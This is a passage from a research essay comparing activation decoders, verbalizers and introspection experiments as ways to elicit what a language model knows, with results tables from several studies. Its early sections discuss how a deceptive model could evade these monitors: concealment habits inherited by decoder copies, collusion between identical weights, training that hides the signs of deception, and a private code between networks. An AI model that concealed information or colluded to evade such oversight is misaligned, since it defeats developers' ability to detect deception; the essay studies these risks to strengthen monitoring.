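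Finally, developers can make reports less reliable by using them in training. Suppose a reporter detects deception, and developers train the subject until the reports stop. The training may have removed the deception or only the signs of it that the reporter could detect, and later reports would look the same in either case. With native self-report, the smallest change that stops the reports may be for the subject to stop admitting deception. With a decoder, the subject's activations may shift until the decoder no longer detects deception in them. Discarding models whose reports look bad has a similar effect, since the models that remain include those whose problems the reporter missed.

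Barez and colleagues describe a related loop, in which developers use automated interpretability to improve models that later do the interpreting. Errors can then reinforce each other, and scores can rise without any gain in understanding. Copied decoders are especially vulnerable to this because, if developers make each new decoder from the latest subject, it inherits any concealment that training has rewarded.

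| Route | Native self-report | Adapted self-report | Self-decoder | Copied decoder | External decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acting subject chooses the words | Yes | Yes, under the adapter's influence | No | No | No |
| The reporter inherits a tendency to conceal | Yes | Yes, unless the adapter overrides it | Yes | Yes, if the copy postdates the tendency and training doesn't remove it | No |
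| Decoder training teaches it to ignore a secret | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, as Bersia and Gaintseva found | Possible |
| The reporter shares the subject's gaps in language | Yes | Yes, unless training fills them | Yes | Yes, unless training fills them | Less likely, but it has gaps of its own |
| The subject alters the activations that the decoder reads | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
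| Developers train the subject on the reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why a copy might still be honest

One reply is that the copy is a frozen snapshot, run separately on a short prompt containing an activation, so it takes no part in the conversation it reports on and has no stake in what the subject is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that a decoder with only one activation is less able to draw further inferences than a model with the full context. If so, it would also be less able to work out which facts the subject would hide.

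This reply is convincing if the concealment depends on the subject's situation, such as a plan it formed during the conversation. It fails if the concealment is a habit, because a model can act out of habit without having a stake in anything. It also fails if the weights contain a lasting goal about the outside world, because the copy then has the same goal. The subject and the copy could cooperate without exchanging messages, since identical or similar weights would tend to lead to the same choice.

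The decoder may even have enough information to recognize its role. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tell it in the prompt that it is a researcher investigating activation vectors from a language model. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting deception with probes (simple classifiers that read activations), suggests that activation oracles may lack a probe's immunity to collusion because they share so much machinery with the base model. Such collusion would require the decoder to keep a goal through its training and be capable enough to act on it. An inherited habit requires much less, so it is the more immediate concern for current models.

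A second reply is that training can reward the copy for leaving nothing out. In a natural language autoencoder, one network, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the subject. The verbalizer's reward depends on how accurate the reconstruction is, so omitting something the activation contains should lower that reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore say that verbalizers "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest".

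This incentive is an advantage over training on questions with known answers, which never penalizes a decoder for omitting a fact that no one asked about. The incentive also doesn't require anyone to know the secret in advance. But the reward depends on the distance between two vectors, so a fact counts in proportion to its effect on the vector, however important it is to an overseer. The verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations, so their descriptions already leave out a good deal. If a hidden fact accounted for half a percent of the variance, leaving it out would lower a score of 70% to about 69.5%. Descriptions are also limited to about 500 tokens, so including a small fact leaves less room for others.

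About 95% of the training text for the verbalizers of Anthropic's Claude models resembled ordinary pretraining text, and the rest came from transcripts used to train earlier Claude models. A verbalizer could earn almost all of the available reward on such text while omitting the rare facts that a deceptive subject has reason to hide.

The argument also assumes that people can read what the verbalizer communicates. As with the bottleneck in the last section, the two networks could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in their finished systems, but in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. They think enough training pressure would probably produce a code. A reward for completeness also doesn't ensure that each claim is true. Their verbalizers made false claims about the input text at a substantial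 rate, which stayed roughly flat during training.

Even so, a verbalizer that inherits a tendency to conceal may still disclose hidden information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized a verbalizer from a model trained to hide its objective, some of the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned that objective.

### Copies from before the concealment

Developers could keep a decoder from inheriting the subject's concealment by copying the subject from a checkpoint saved before it learned to conceal. Some already use decoders from earlier versions for other reasons, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start their decoders for the most capable Claude models from early checkpoints. They report that decoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions, though they did not study this carefully.

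The approach assumes that the older copy can still interpret the newer model's activations. For small changes, it apparently can. The oracle that recovered 94% of the secret words in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment was trained only on the original model's activations. In *Telling FIBS*, an oracle built on the base model distinguished hidden-goal models' lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though these models' activations differed slightly from those it was trained on. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B could explain the activations of its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, about as well as a copy of the successor could. They scored 49.3 and 49.7 respectively, on a scale where 100 means the descriptions perfectly predict which words produce a strong response.

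Using a checkpoint from before the concealment also assumes that developers know when it began. In the experiments with hidden words and goals, they know because they added the secret themselves by fine-tuning. If the tendency to conceal emerged gradually over a long training run, there would be no obvious checkpoint to go back to. An earlier checkpoint is more likely to predate the concealment, but it also differs more from the subject and may lack concepts that the subject learned later.

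A verbalizer copied from an earlier version of the model may avoid inheriting a tendency to conceal, but it may also lack the knowledge needed to describe the secret. The verbalizer that started from a concealing model sometimes named a fictional Oxford study, although its training text did not mention the study. The concealing model had learned about its own biases from synthetic documents describing that study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the starting weights had implicit knowledge of the documents. A verbalizer copied before the model read them might have detected something unusual, but it could not have named the study.

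### Decoders from another model

An external decoder doesn't inherit the subject's habits or goals, but it makes more mistakes. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain Llama-3.1-8B's activations, it scored 21.1, less than half the copy's score. These mistakes make deception harder to identify. If the decoder doesn't mention tampering, the subject may have hidden it or the decoder may have misread the activation. If the decoder often raises false alarms, auditors may dismiss a real one.

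A capable external decoder is another model that developers have to trust. It could have hidden goals of its own, or goals similar enough to the subject's that it has a reason to cover for the subject. Barez and colleagues rate introspective methods "low" for robustness to deception. They give automated methods the same rating, even though these often use separate language models to produce explanations, so using different weights is evidently not enough for a better rating. Developers could choose a small decoder too weak to scheme, but it might also be too weak to understand a much more capable subject.

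An external decoder is most useful as a check on another reporter, because the two are less likely to share a tendency to conceal. If the subject denies tampering while an older copy and an external decoder both report it, developers have a good reason to investigate. If neither decoder reports tampering, that is weaker evidence that none occurred, because the subject may have altered the activations that both decoders read, or both may have learned to say what a human would believe.

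## Training experiments: the subject's own weights against another model's

Researchers have trained copies of the subject and decoders built from other models on the same data to test whether reusing the subject's weights makes it easier to translate its activations into language. The copies do much better when there are few training examples. However, a model closely related to the subject can do as well as a copy, and external decoders catch up when they are larger or when researchers first align the decoders' activations with the subject's.

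### How decoders learn to read activations

The earliest decoders, such as SelfIE and Patchscopes, were not trained for the task and relied on the model's ability to explain words. In the version of SelfIE that Li and colleagues tested, the prompt asks for the meaning of a word, with the activation in the word's place. These untrained decoders give unreliable answers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* compared both methods with trained decoders on questions about short texts, scoring each answer by its similarity in meaning to the correct one. For activations from Qwen3-4B, the trained decoders scored between 0.23 and 0.35, while SelfIE and Patchscopes scored about −0.2.

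Pan and colleagues trained a decoder on questions and answers instead, and called the task LatentQA. In one example, they put the instruction "Imagine you are a pirate" before a question about the colour of the sky, and saved the subject's activations as it processed the prompt. Another language model then wrote questions and answers about how the assistant would behave. The decoder received the activations with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and learned to answer "Like a pirate". The dataset had 16,732 examples. About half were about information given in the prompt, and the rest were about goals or personas the subject had to adopt.

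A decoder can take a shortcut on this task by reading the instruction's words from the activations at those words. For some examples, Pan and colleagues therefore gave the decoder only the activations from the question that followed, which still carry information about the instruction.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on Pan and colleagues' questions and two other kinds of data. The first was seven classification datasets rewritten as yes-or-no questions. The second was an unlabelled task in which the decoder received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to produce up to 20 of the tokens before or after them. The full mixture had about a million examples, and training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Both more data and more varied data helped. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, a mixture with 60% from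 the unlabelled task did better on most tests than one with none.

Neither group compared a copy with an external decoder. Pan and colleagues did compare their decoder with GPT-4 at guessing which famous person or character a hidden system prompt had told the subject to imitate. GPT-4 read the whole visible conversation, while the decoder read only the subject's activations on the user's messages. The decoder's accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher, but those activations carried traces of the hidden prompt, which GPT-4 never saw. The result therefore isn't evidence of privileged access, which requires an advantage over an equally informed outsider.

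A more recent approach freezes the subject's weights and trains only a small adapter for the vectors. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, the adapter has a few thousand parameters and learns from vectors paired with known descriptions, which interpretability researchers already produce in bulk. With the adapter, the model describes its own vectors reliably, and sometimes more accurately than the training descriptions do. When the model answers a multi-step question without visible reasoning, the method can often recover the intermediate fact the model worked out.

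An adapter this small can't store a dictionary of the subject's concepts, so the frozen weights must already be able to do most of the translation once the vector is in a suitable form. This supports the argument for reusing the subject's own weights, but it doesn't show how much worse another model would do.

### A copy, its relatives and an outsider

Li and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. To test it, they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, three related Llama models and Qwen3-8B to explain the original Llama-3.1-8B's computations.

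The training data came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations down into many directions, called features, that each ideally stand for one concept. Neuronpedia, a public database, has a short description of each feature, which a language model wrote based on the texts where the feature was most active. Each decoder received a feature's direction as a vector and learned to produce that feature's description.

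Li and colleagues then tested the decoders on 1,550 features held out of training. GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each description matched the one on Neuronpedia. For a second measure, the simulator score, another model used the description to predict how active the feature would be on each word of a text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activity, multiplied by 100.

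The experiments also included two kinds of vector that the decoders had not seen in training: the subject's full activations on web text, and the difference between its activations on two sentences that state different facts. These vectors have no reference descriptions, so they have only simulator scores.

| Decoder | Held-out features, judge | Held-out features, simulator | Full activations, simulator | Activation differences, simulator |
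|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the subject | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Copy, trained with LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Predecessor, Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-aligned projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
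| Lookup of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained copy (SelfIE), best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On held-out features, the copy beat Qwen3-8B by about six points on the judge's scale, far less than its lead on full activations. The lead on full activations is more relevant to ELK, because a reporter in use will have to describe activations unlike those in its training data.

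On full activations, Qwen3-8B also did worse than two methods without training. The untrained copy scored 43.3, though this is an upper bound because it counts only the best of five attempts. The lookup method, which finds the training feature most similar to the new vector and repeats its description, scored 38.9. Qwen3-8B had learned from the same descriptions, so it seems to have had trouble interpreting the subject's vectors rather than finding words for them.

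The copy also learned faster. Li and colleagues trained the copy and Qwen3-8B on subsets of the data. With 0.8% of it, or 1,024 features per layer, the two decoders reached these shares of their own final scores:

| Test | Copy | Qwen3-8B | Nearest-feature lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out features, judge | 71% | 35% | 55% |
| Held-out features, simulator | 80% | 24% | 56% |
| Full activations | 89% | 46% | 55% |
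| Activation differences | 81% | 66% | 75% |

Multiplying these shares by the final scores puts the copy at about 54 on the judge's scale at this point and Qwen3-8B at about 25. Qwen3-8B was therefore still below the untrained copy's 40 and needed considerably more data to overtake that score. The cost argument predicts this pattern.

### Shared coordinates

Llama-3-8B, the subject's predecessor, is a different model, yet it did about as well as the subject's copy on both held-out features and full activations. This complicates the idea of privileged access. If privileged access meant that a model has special insight into itself, the copy should have done better.

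Li and colleagues suggest that a decoder's performance depends on how similar its activations are to the subject's. They ran the models on the same texts and compared the activation vectors at matching positions. On one measure of similarity, the predecessor scored 96.6%, the instruction-tuned version 85.3%, the 70B model 21.5% after alignment, and Qwen3-8B 0.1%. Decoders with more similar activations generally gave better descriptions.

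Two models may have the same concepts even when the score is low, because they may represent those concepts with different coordinates. Imagine models whose activations have only two numbers. The subject represents theft as (1, 0) and rain as (0, 1), and another model represents theft as (0, 1) and rain as (−1, 0). If an experimenter inserts the subject's theft vector into the second model, the second model will treat it as the opposite of rain. A rotation that sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0) corrects this. Researchers can find the rotation by running both models on the same texts and matching the vectors, without knowing which texts are about theft.

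Something similar helped the 70B model, which needs a projection matrix because its vectors have more dimensions than the subject's. Li and colleagues trained one version of this decoder starting from a random projection, and another starting from a projection already trained to turn the subject's activations into the 70B model's activations on the same text. Starting from the trained projection raised the judge's score from 63.9 to 74.1 and the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

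This is better evidence than the correlation between similarity and performance, because the decoder and its training examples were the same in both runs. Alignment closed about 84% of the gap to the copy that also used LoRA on held-out features, and 56% on full activations. The second figure may be somewhat too high, since the alignment used full activations from the same collection of web text as the test. But the score on activation differences, which came from another dataset, also rose, from 12.2 to 20.6.

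Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B no such help and started its projection at random. They say it needs a projection because its vectors differ in length from the subject's, although their appendix gives a length of 4,096 for both. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries, and the method calls for a separate matrix for each layer. In the run with 0.8% of the data, Qwen3-8B would have had to learn each one from about a thousand examples. Its slow start may therefore reflect the need to learn new coordinates rather than a lack of suitable concepts. Learning curves for the predecessor and the aligned 70B model would have helped to separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues plotted them only for the copy and Qwen3-8B.

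A failed early experiment also fits the coordinate explanation. Li and colleagues tried to train decoders on features from other components of the subject, whose vectors don't belong to the main stream that passes from layer to layer, but the decoders described these features poorly. The researchers hypothesize that a vector must go into the same type of location it came from. If so, a model can't easily interpret even its own internal vectors when they arrive in an unfamiliar format.

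A good decoder needs more than activations similar to the subject's. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with Gemma-2-9B as the subject, the copy scored 43.5, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Instruction tuning probably moved the decoder's activations slightly away from the subject's, but it also made the model better at carrying out requests, which mattered more in this comparison.

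A copy's advantage seems to come largely from a low D, the term in the cost formula for the difficulty of reading the subject's concepts. Part of that difficulty is matching coordinates, which developers can do with unlabelled text. The remaining gap between the aligned 70B model and the copy could reflect concepts that don't correspond, or a relationship too complicated for one matrix to capture.

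### Predicting the effects of interventions

Li and colleagues also trained decoders to predict what would happen if an experimenter interfered with the subject. They first used Qwen3-8B as the subject and Llama-3.1-8B as the outsider, then swapped the two.

The first task uses activation patching, in which experimenters replace an activation from one text with the corresponding activation from another. For example, while the subject completes "Paris is the capital of", experimenters might swap in an activation from "Rome is the capital of". The decoder receives the original text, the new activation and the location where it will be inserted. It must predict whether the subject's answer will change and what it will be.

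The second task is input ablation, which removes part of the prompt. The subject answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The decoder sees the question and the hint and must predict what the subject would answer without the hint. This task involves no activations. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right in every part:

| Subject | Decoder | Activation patching | Input ablation |
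|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Copy | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Copy, without the activation | 59.9 | Not applicable |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained copy | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy, without the activation | 45.2 | Not applicable |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained copy | 3.2 | 8.1 |

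Each subject's copy beat the other model at both tasks, so the advantage can't come from one of the two models being better at explanation in general. The untrained models did very badly, which means copies need training before they can use whatever advantage they have.

However, much of the advantage has little to do with reading activations. When Li and colleagues trained the copy of Qwen3-8B on the patching task without the activation, it still scored 59.9, above the outsider's 54.1 with the activation. Without the activation, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B also beat the outsider. In about half the patching examples, the subject's answer doesn't change, so the decoder only has to give the subject's original answer. A copy can probably work this out by processing the text much as the subject did. Li and colleagues didn't train an outsider without the activation, so it is unclear how much the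 activation helped it.

The same shortcut works even better for input ablation. A copy can ignore the hint, answer the question itself and report that answer as the subject's. This would explain why the copy of Qwen3-8B led by 25 points on this task and by only 10 on patching. These results show that a copy is good at predicting the subject's behaviour, which introspection experiments examine more directly, but they are weaker evidence that it is good at translating the subject's internal state.

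### Giving the external decoder a better adapter

Qwen3-8B had only a simple projection in the feature experiments, whereas *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested external decoders with a more powerful adapter and a lot of data. The adapter has about 241 million parameters and converts one activation into 64 word-like vectors. In the first training stage, the adapter learns to help a frozen decoder reconstruct the text that produced the activation, using about 469,000 texts. In the second, the adapter and a LoRA on the decoder learn together from about 951,000 questions and answers. The texts are no longer than 64 tokens, and the decoder is never given them.

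In the study, decoders from the subject's own weights generally did better than a shared external decoder, Qwen3-4B, for subjects from the Llama and Gemma families. But the study computed confidence intervals for only two subjects, by repeatedly resampling the 1,500 test questions, and the differences were small. The scores below run roughly from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, and BERTScore measures similarity in meaning.

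| Subject | Measure | Lead of the subject's own weights | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ROUGE-L | 0.012 | 0.002 to 0.022 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BERTScore | 0.010 | −0.000 to 0.020 |
| Gemma-3-4B | ROUGE-L | 0.004 | −0.006 to 0.015 |
| Gemma-3-4B | BERTScore | −0.004 | −0.014 to 0.006 |

Only the first interval clearly excludes zero, and the researchers describe the two arrangements as largely comparable. The comparison for Llama-3.1-8B also favours the subject's own weights for an unrelated reason, which is that they belong to a model twice as large as Qwen3-4B. Results for external decoders of different sizes, all reading the same subject, suggest how much this matters:

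| Decoder for Llama-3.1-8B | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Subject's own weights | 0.286 | 0.379 |

An external decoder of about the same size as the subject performs slightly worse than the subject's own weights, and one with 14 billion parameters performs slightly better. The study gives no confidence interval for either difference, so neither ranking is certain.

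The paper's text contradicts its table on Qwen3-8B. According to the text, this decoder did worse than Qwen3-4B on every measure of its answers, which the researchers take as a sign that a larger decoder doesn't guarantee better explanations. In the table, Qwen3-8B scores higher on three of the four measures and 0.001 lower on BERTScore. If the table is right, performance almost always rose with decoder size.

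These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose Qwen decoder performed far worse than the copy. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. A large adapter trained on hundreds of thousands of examples can learn the subject's coordinates, so starting from the subject's weights matters less. The tests also differed. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses questions about texts like those in training, while the copy's lead in Li and colleagues' experiments was largest on unfamiliar vectors.

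In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B as a decoder to answer questions about Llama-3.1-8B's activations, then froze it and trained only a new adapter for Qwen3-4B's own activations. This scored slightly higher than training both the decoder and the adapter for the new subject, with a BERTScore of 0.347 against 0.344. In the other direction, with a decoder first trained on Qwen3-4B's activations and a new adapter for Llama-3.1-8B's, the score fell from 0.369 to 0.346. Most of the skill of answering questions about activations therefore seems to transfer between subjects, with the adapter handling what is specific to each.

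Qwen3-4B could even read Yi-1.5-34B, a subject more than eight times its size, and scored higher on it than on any of the smaller subjects. This is mildly encouraging for using a small, trusted decoder to monitor a more capable model. However, the questions were about simple facts and themes in short texts, so answering them didn't require any concept that a small model would lack.

All of these decoders made many mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini and another model checked a sample of answers from a decoder built from the subject's own weights, comparing them with the original texts. They found the details at least partly supported in 24–30% of answers to factual questions and only 4–6% of summaries. When accuracy is this low, a small difference between two decoders is little evidence of whether either could serve as a reporter.

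### A large decoder for a small subject

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, tested a much simpler adapter with a larger decoder. They trained Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters to describe their own SAE features, again using labels from Neuronpedia. They inserted each feature at the layer it came from and trained only the layers after it, so the feature was already in the right coordinates. A judge decided whether each description agreed with the label.

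The untrained 27B model agreed with the labels less than 3% of the time. After training on 1,500 features, it agreed on 36.4% of a broad sample of test features, about 70% of the 52.3% it reached after 48,000. Li and colleagues' copy similarly made rapid progress early in training.

Meng and colleagues then used the 27B decoder to describe features of the two smaller models. They ran each smaller model and the 27B model on the same unlabelled text and trained a single matrix plus a constant to convert one model's activations into the other's. The 27B decoder received no further training and no labelled features from the smaller models. The decoders trained from the smaller models' own weights each learned from 24,000 labelled features.

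| Subject | Decoder | Broad sample | Low-index features, best labels | Broad sample, best labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Own weights | 17.6% | 35.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B with adapter | 18.2% | 39.0% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Own weights | 37.6% | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B with adapter | 32.8% | 49.0% | 32.1% |

The 27B model described the 1B model's features slightly better than the 1B model did. Its lead on the first test was only six features out of a thousand, and Meng and colleagues ran each experiment only once. When trained on half as many features, the 1B model's own decoder scored 19.6% on that test, higher than the 27B decoder's 18.2%. The 27B model's lead on the third test, 27 features out of a thousand, is more convincing.

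For the 4B model, its own weights clearly worked better than the larger decoder's. A larger decoder can apparently compensate for imperfect alignment when the subject is too weak to describe itself well, but not when the subject is fairly capable. That is discouraging for external decoders, since the subjects that developers most need to check will be highly capable. The 27B decoder also belongs to the same family as its subjects and uses the same tokenizer, so aligning them with the matrix was easier than it would have been between, say, Gemma and Qwen.

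Still, the external decoder did this well without any labelled examples from either subject. A copy of the subject needs fewer labels than an external decoder trained from scratch, but an external decoder that has already learned to describe another model may need no new ones. This could matter where labels are expensive or unreliable. At least within one family of models, developers also don't have to choose between training with few labels and using a decoder with different weights.

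### What the labels leave open

None of these experiments can separate a direct translator from a human simulator, because people or existing tools could already find out all the correct answers. On Neuronpedia, for instance, a language model infers the description of a feature from example texts. A decoder could learn to say what the feature represents in the subject or what such a labeller would write, and the two strategies agree whenever the labeller is right.

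Some decoders improve on their labels. Neuronpedia labels one feature as being about technical terms and computational processes, although the feature is active on phrases like "rather than". Li and colleagues' decoder correctly described it as being about comparisons and contrasts. Li and colleagues also examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest score. They found that the decoder was clearly mistaken in only about 27% of cases, and that the label was ambiguous or wrong in about 43%.

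But these labelling mistakes look random. A decoder can't predict random mistakes, so it does best in training by giving the correct description. The mistakes in the vault are systematic, so a decoder can learn to predict them, and training rewards it for doing so. Correcting random errors therefore doesn't show that a decoder would resist the systematic errors that create the ELK problem.

The question-answering experiments have the same limitation in a simpler form, since anyone who reads the text can answer the questions. Some of the training may even favour simulation. Karvonen and colleagues train oracles to produce the words before an activation, and the first stage of *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains the adapter to reconstruct the whole text. This training lowers O, the difficulty of recovering what the human sees, because a decoder that is good at text inversion has already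 learned much of what a human simulator needs.

Li and colleagues' intervention experiments are partly an exception. Their labels record what the subject did, which a person could not reliably guess from the text, so a decoder that imitated human guesses would do badly. But a copy of the subject can do well by repeating the subject's processing, which is neither translation nor human simulation. The copy would also repeat the subject's mistakes, and it could do well without being able to report anything the subject knows but doesn't say.

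In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, starting from the subject's own weights rather than another model's helped most consistently on questions about specific facts in the input text, such as a person's profession, and less consistently on classification and summaries. Using the subject's weights may therefore make it easier to recover what the subject read, which would help a human simulator at least as much as a direct translator.

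## Introspection experiments: what models know about themselves

In native and adapted self-report, the subject receives only a question about itself, with no activation. A correct answer might come from the subject's current internal state, from something it learned about itself in training, or from clues in the text. Experimenters try to rule out the last two by giving the same evidence to a different model. If the subject still does better, it may have privileged access.

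### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, set out the form of the test that later studies use. They first fine-tune model A to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then fine-tune model B on the same number and mix of examples of A's behaviour. Finally, they ask both models what A would do on new tasks, where only A can draw on A's internal state.

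The questions are about a property of A's answer, because A could otherwise ignore the hypothetical wording and respond to the prompt. For example, A has to predict the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions are about whether A would continue a sequence with an even number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models must answer without writing out any reasoning.

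Training used 30,000 examples from various datasets. The test used datasets the models had not seen, but the same kinds of property.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when trained on itself | Accuracy of an outsider trained on the same behaviour | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 12.8 points |

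Each model predicted its own behavior more accurately than another model did, so the result can't come from one model being better at prediction in general. More data didn't close the gap either. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, however, the self-prediction advantage was only 0.8 points.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The examples contained no questions about the model itself, but training on them also changed its behaviour on other prompts. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, whereas a memorized self-description would have matched the old behaviour more often.

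Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would answer and then extracting the property. This would explain why models failed on properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review or the name of a story's main character. A model can't work out a whole story internally before it produces the first word of its reply. Models also had no advantage over other models at predicting whether they themselves would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

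Like the copies that predicted the effects of interventions, a model that simulates itself can correctly predict what it would say without reporting what it knows. For example, it could correctly predict that it would call the diamond safe even if a thief had taken it.

### Near relatives as outsiders

A model might predict its own behavior better than a model trained on different data can, without introspecting, because it is more similar to itself than the other model is. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise this objection to the experiments of Binder and colleagues. They propose a stricter test, in which a model must predict its own behavior better than an almost identical model can, such as the same model trained from a different random seed.

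They ran this test on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning. For pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, that differ in one grammatical feature, they measured each model's preference in two ways:

- direct preference: log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability that the model gives to a sentence;
- prompted preference: the same kind of difference between the answers "1" and "2" when a prompt asks which sentence is better, averaged over both orders.

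If a model has privileged access to itself, its prompted answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match a similar model's. Song and colleagues found no such effect on the 294 pairs where models disagreed enough to be informative. The correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Correlations were somewhat higher between similar models, but once the analysis controlled for similarity, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, gave the same result on four datasets of 1,000 items each.

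This is consistent with the earlier result, because the models in *Looking Inward* also predicted themselves poorly before training. But the earlier result may have another explanation. Binder and colleagues never compared a trained model with another model that differed only in its random seed. A closely related model might have done just as well, as Llama-3-8B did in the feature experiments.

Another dispute concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked a model to write a sentence and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a lightweight form of introspection, because the temperature had influenced the sentence, which had influenced the answer. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged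 Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a patient who learns that they have a fever by reading a thermometer, which anyone else could also read. They argue that introspection should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. When the researchers kept only the clearly low or high temperatures, the models judged their own setting no better than chance and no better than they judged other models' settings.

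Temperature, however, is unusually hard for a model to introspect on. The sampling software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so no activation directly represents it. At best, a model could detect that its text contained words to which it had assigned low probability. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can report knowledge that it must represent to do its task, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera.

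### Conflicting results in 2026

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations instead of predictions. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A different model, the predictor, then guesses what the first model would say about a patient who differs in at most two respects. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

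(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The researchers applied the measure to 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, using five predictors. The explanations produced 11.0–36.5% of the possible improvement. They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the original question.

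| Model family | Score with own explanations | Score with outsiders' explanations | Lead, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points (1.8 to 3.6) |

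The lead is consistent but small. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without an explanation, a lead of 4.3 points on this scale amounts to about 1.3 more correct predictions per hundred. Some of the lead may come from reasoning text that the subject produced before answering and the outsider did not have. However, the Gemma models don't produce such text and still had an advantage.

The outsiders also had less information about the subject than in Binder and colleagues' test, where model B trains on thousands of examples of model A's behaviour. Here the outsider had only given the same answer as the subject to one question, perhaps for different reasons. A model that had been given the subject's other answers might have explained the subject's answers as well as the subject did.

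Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

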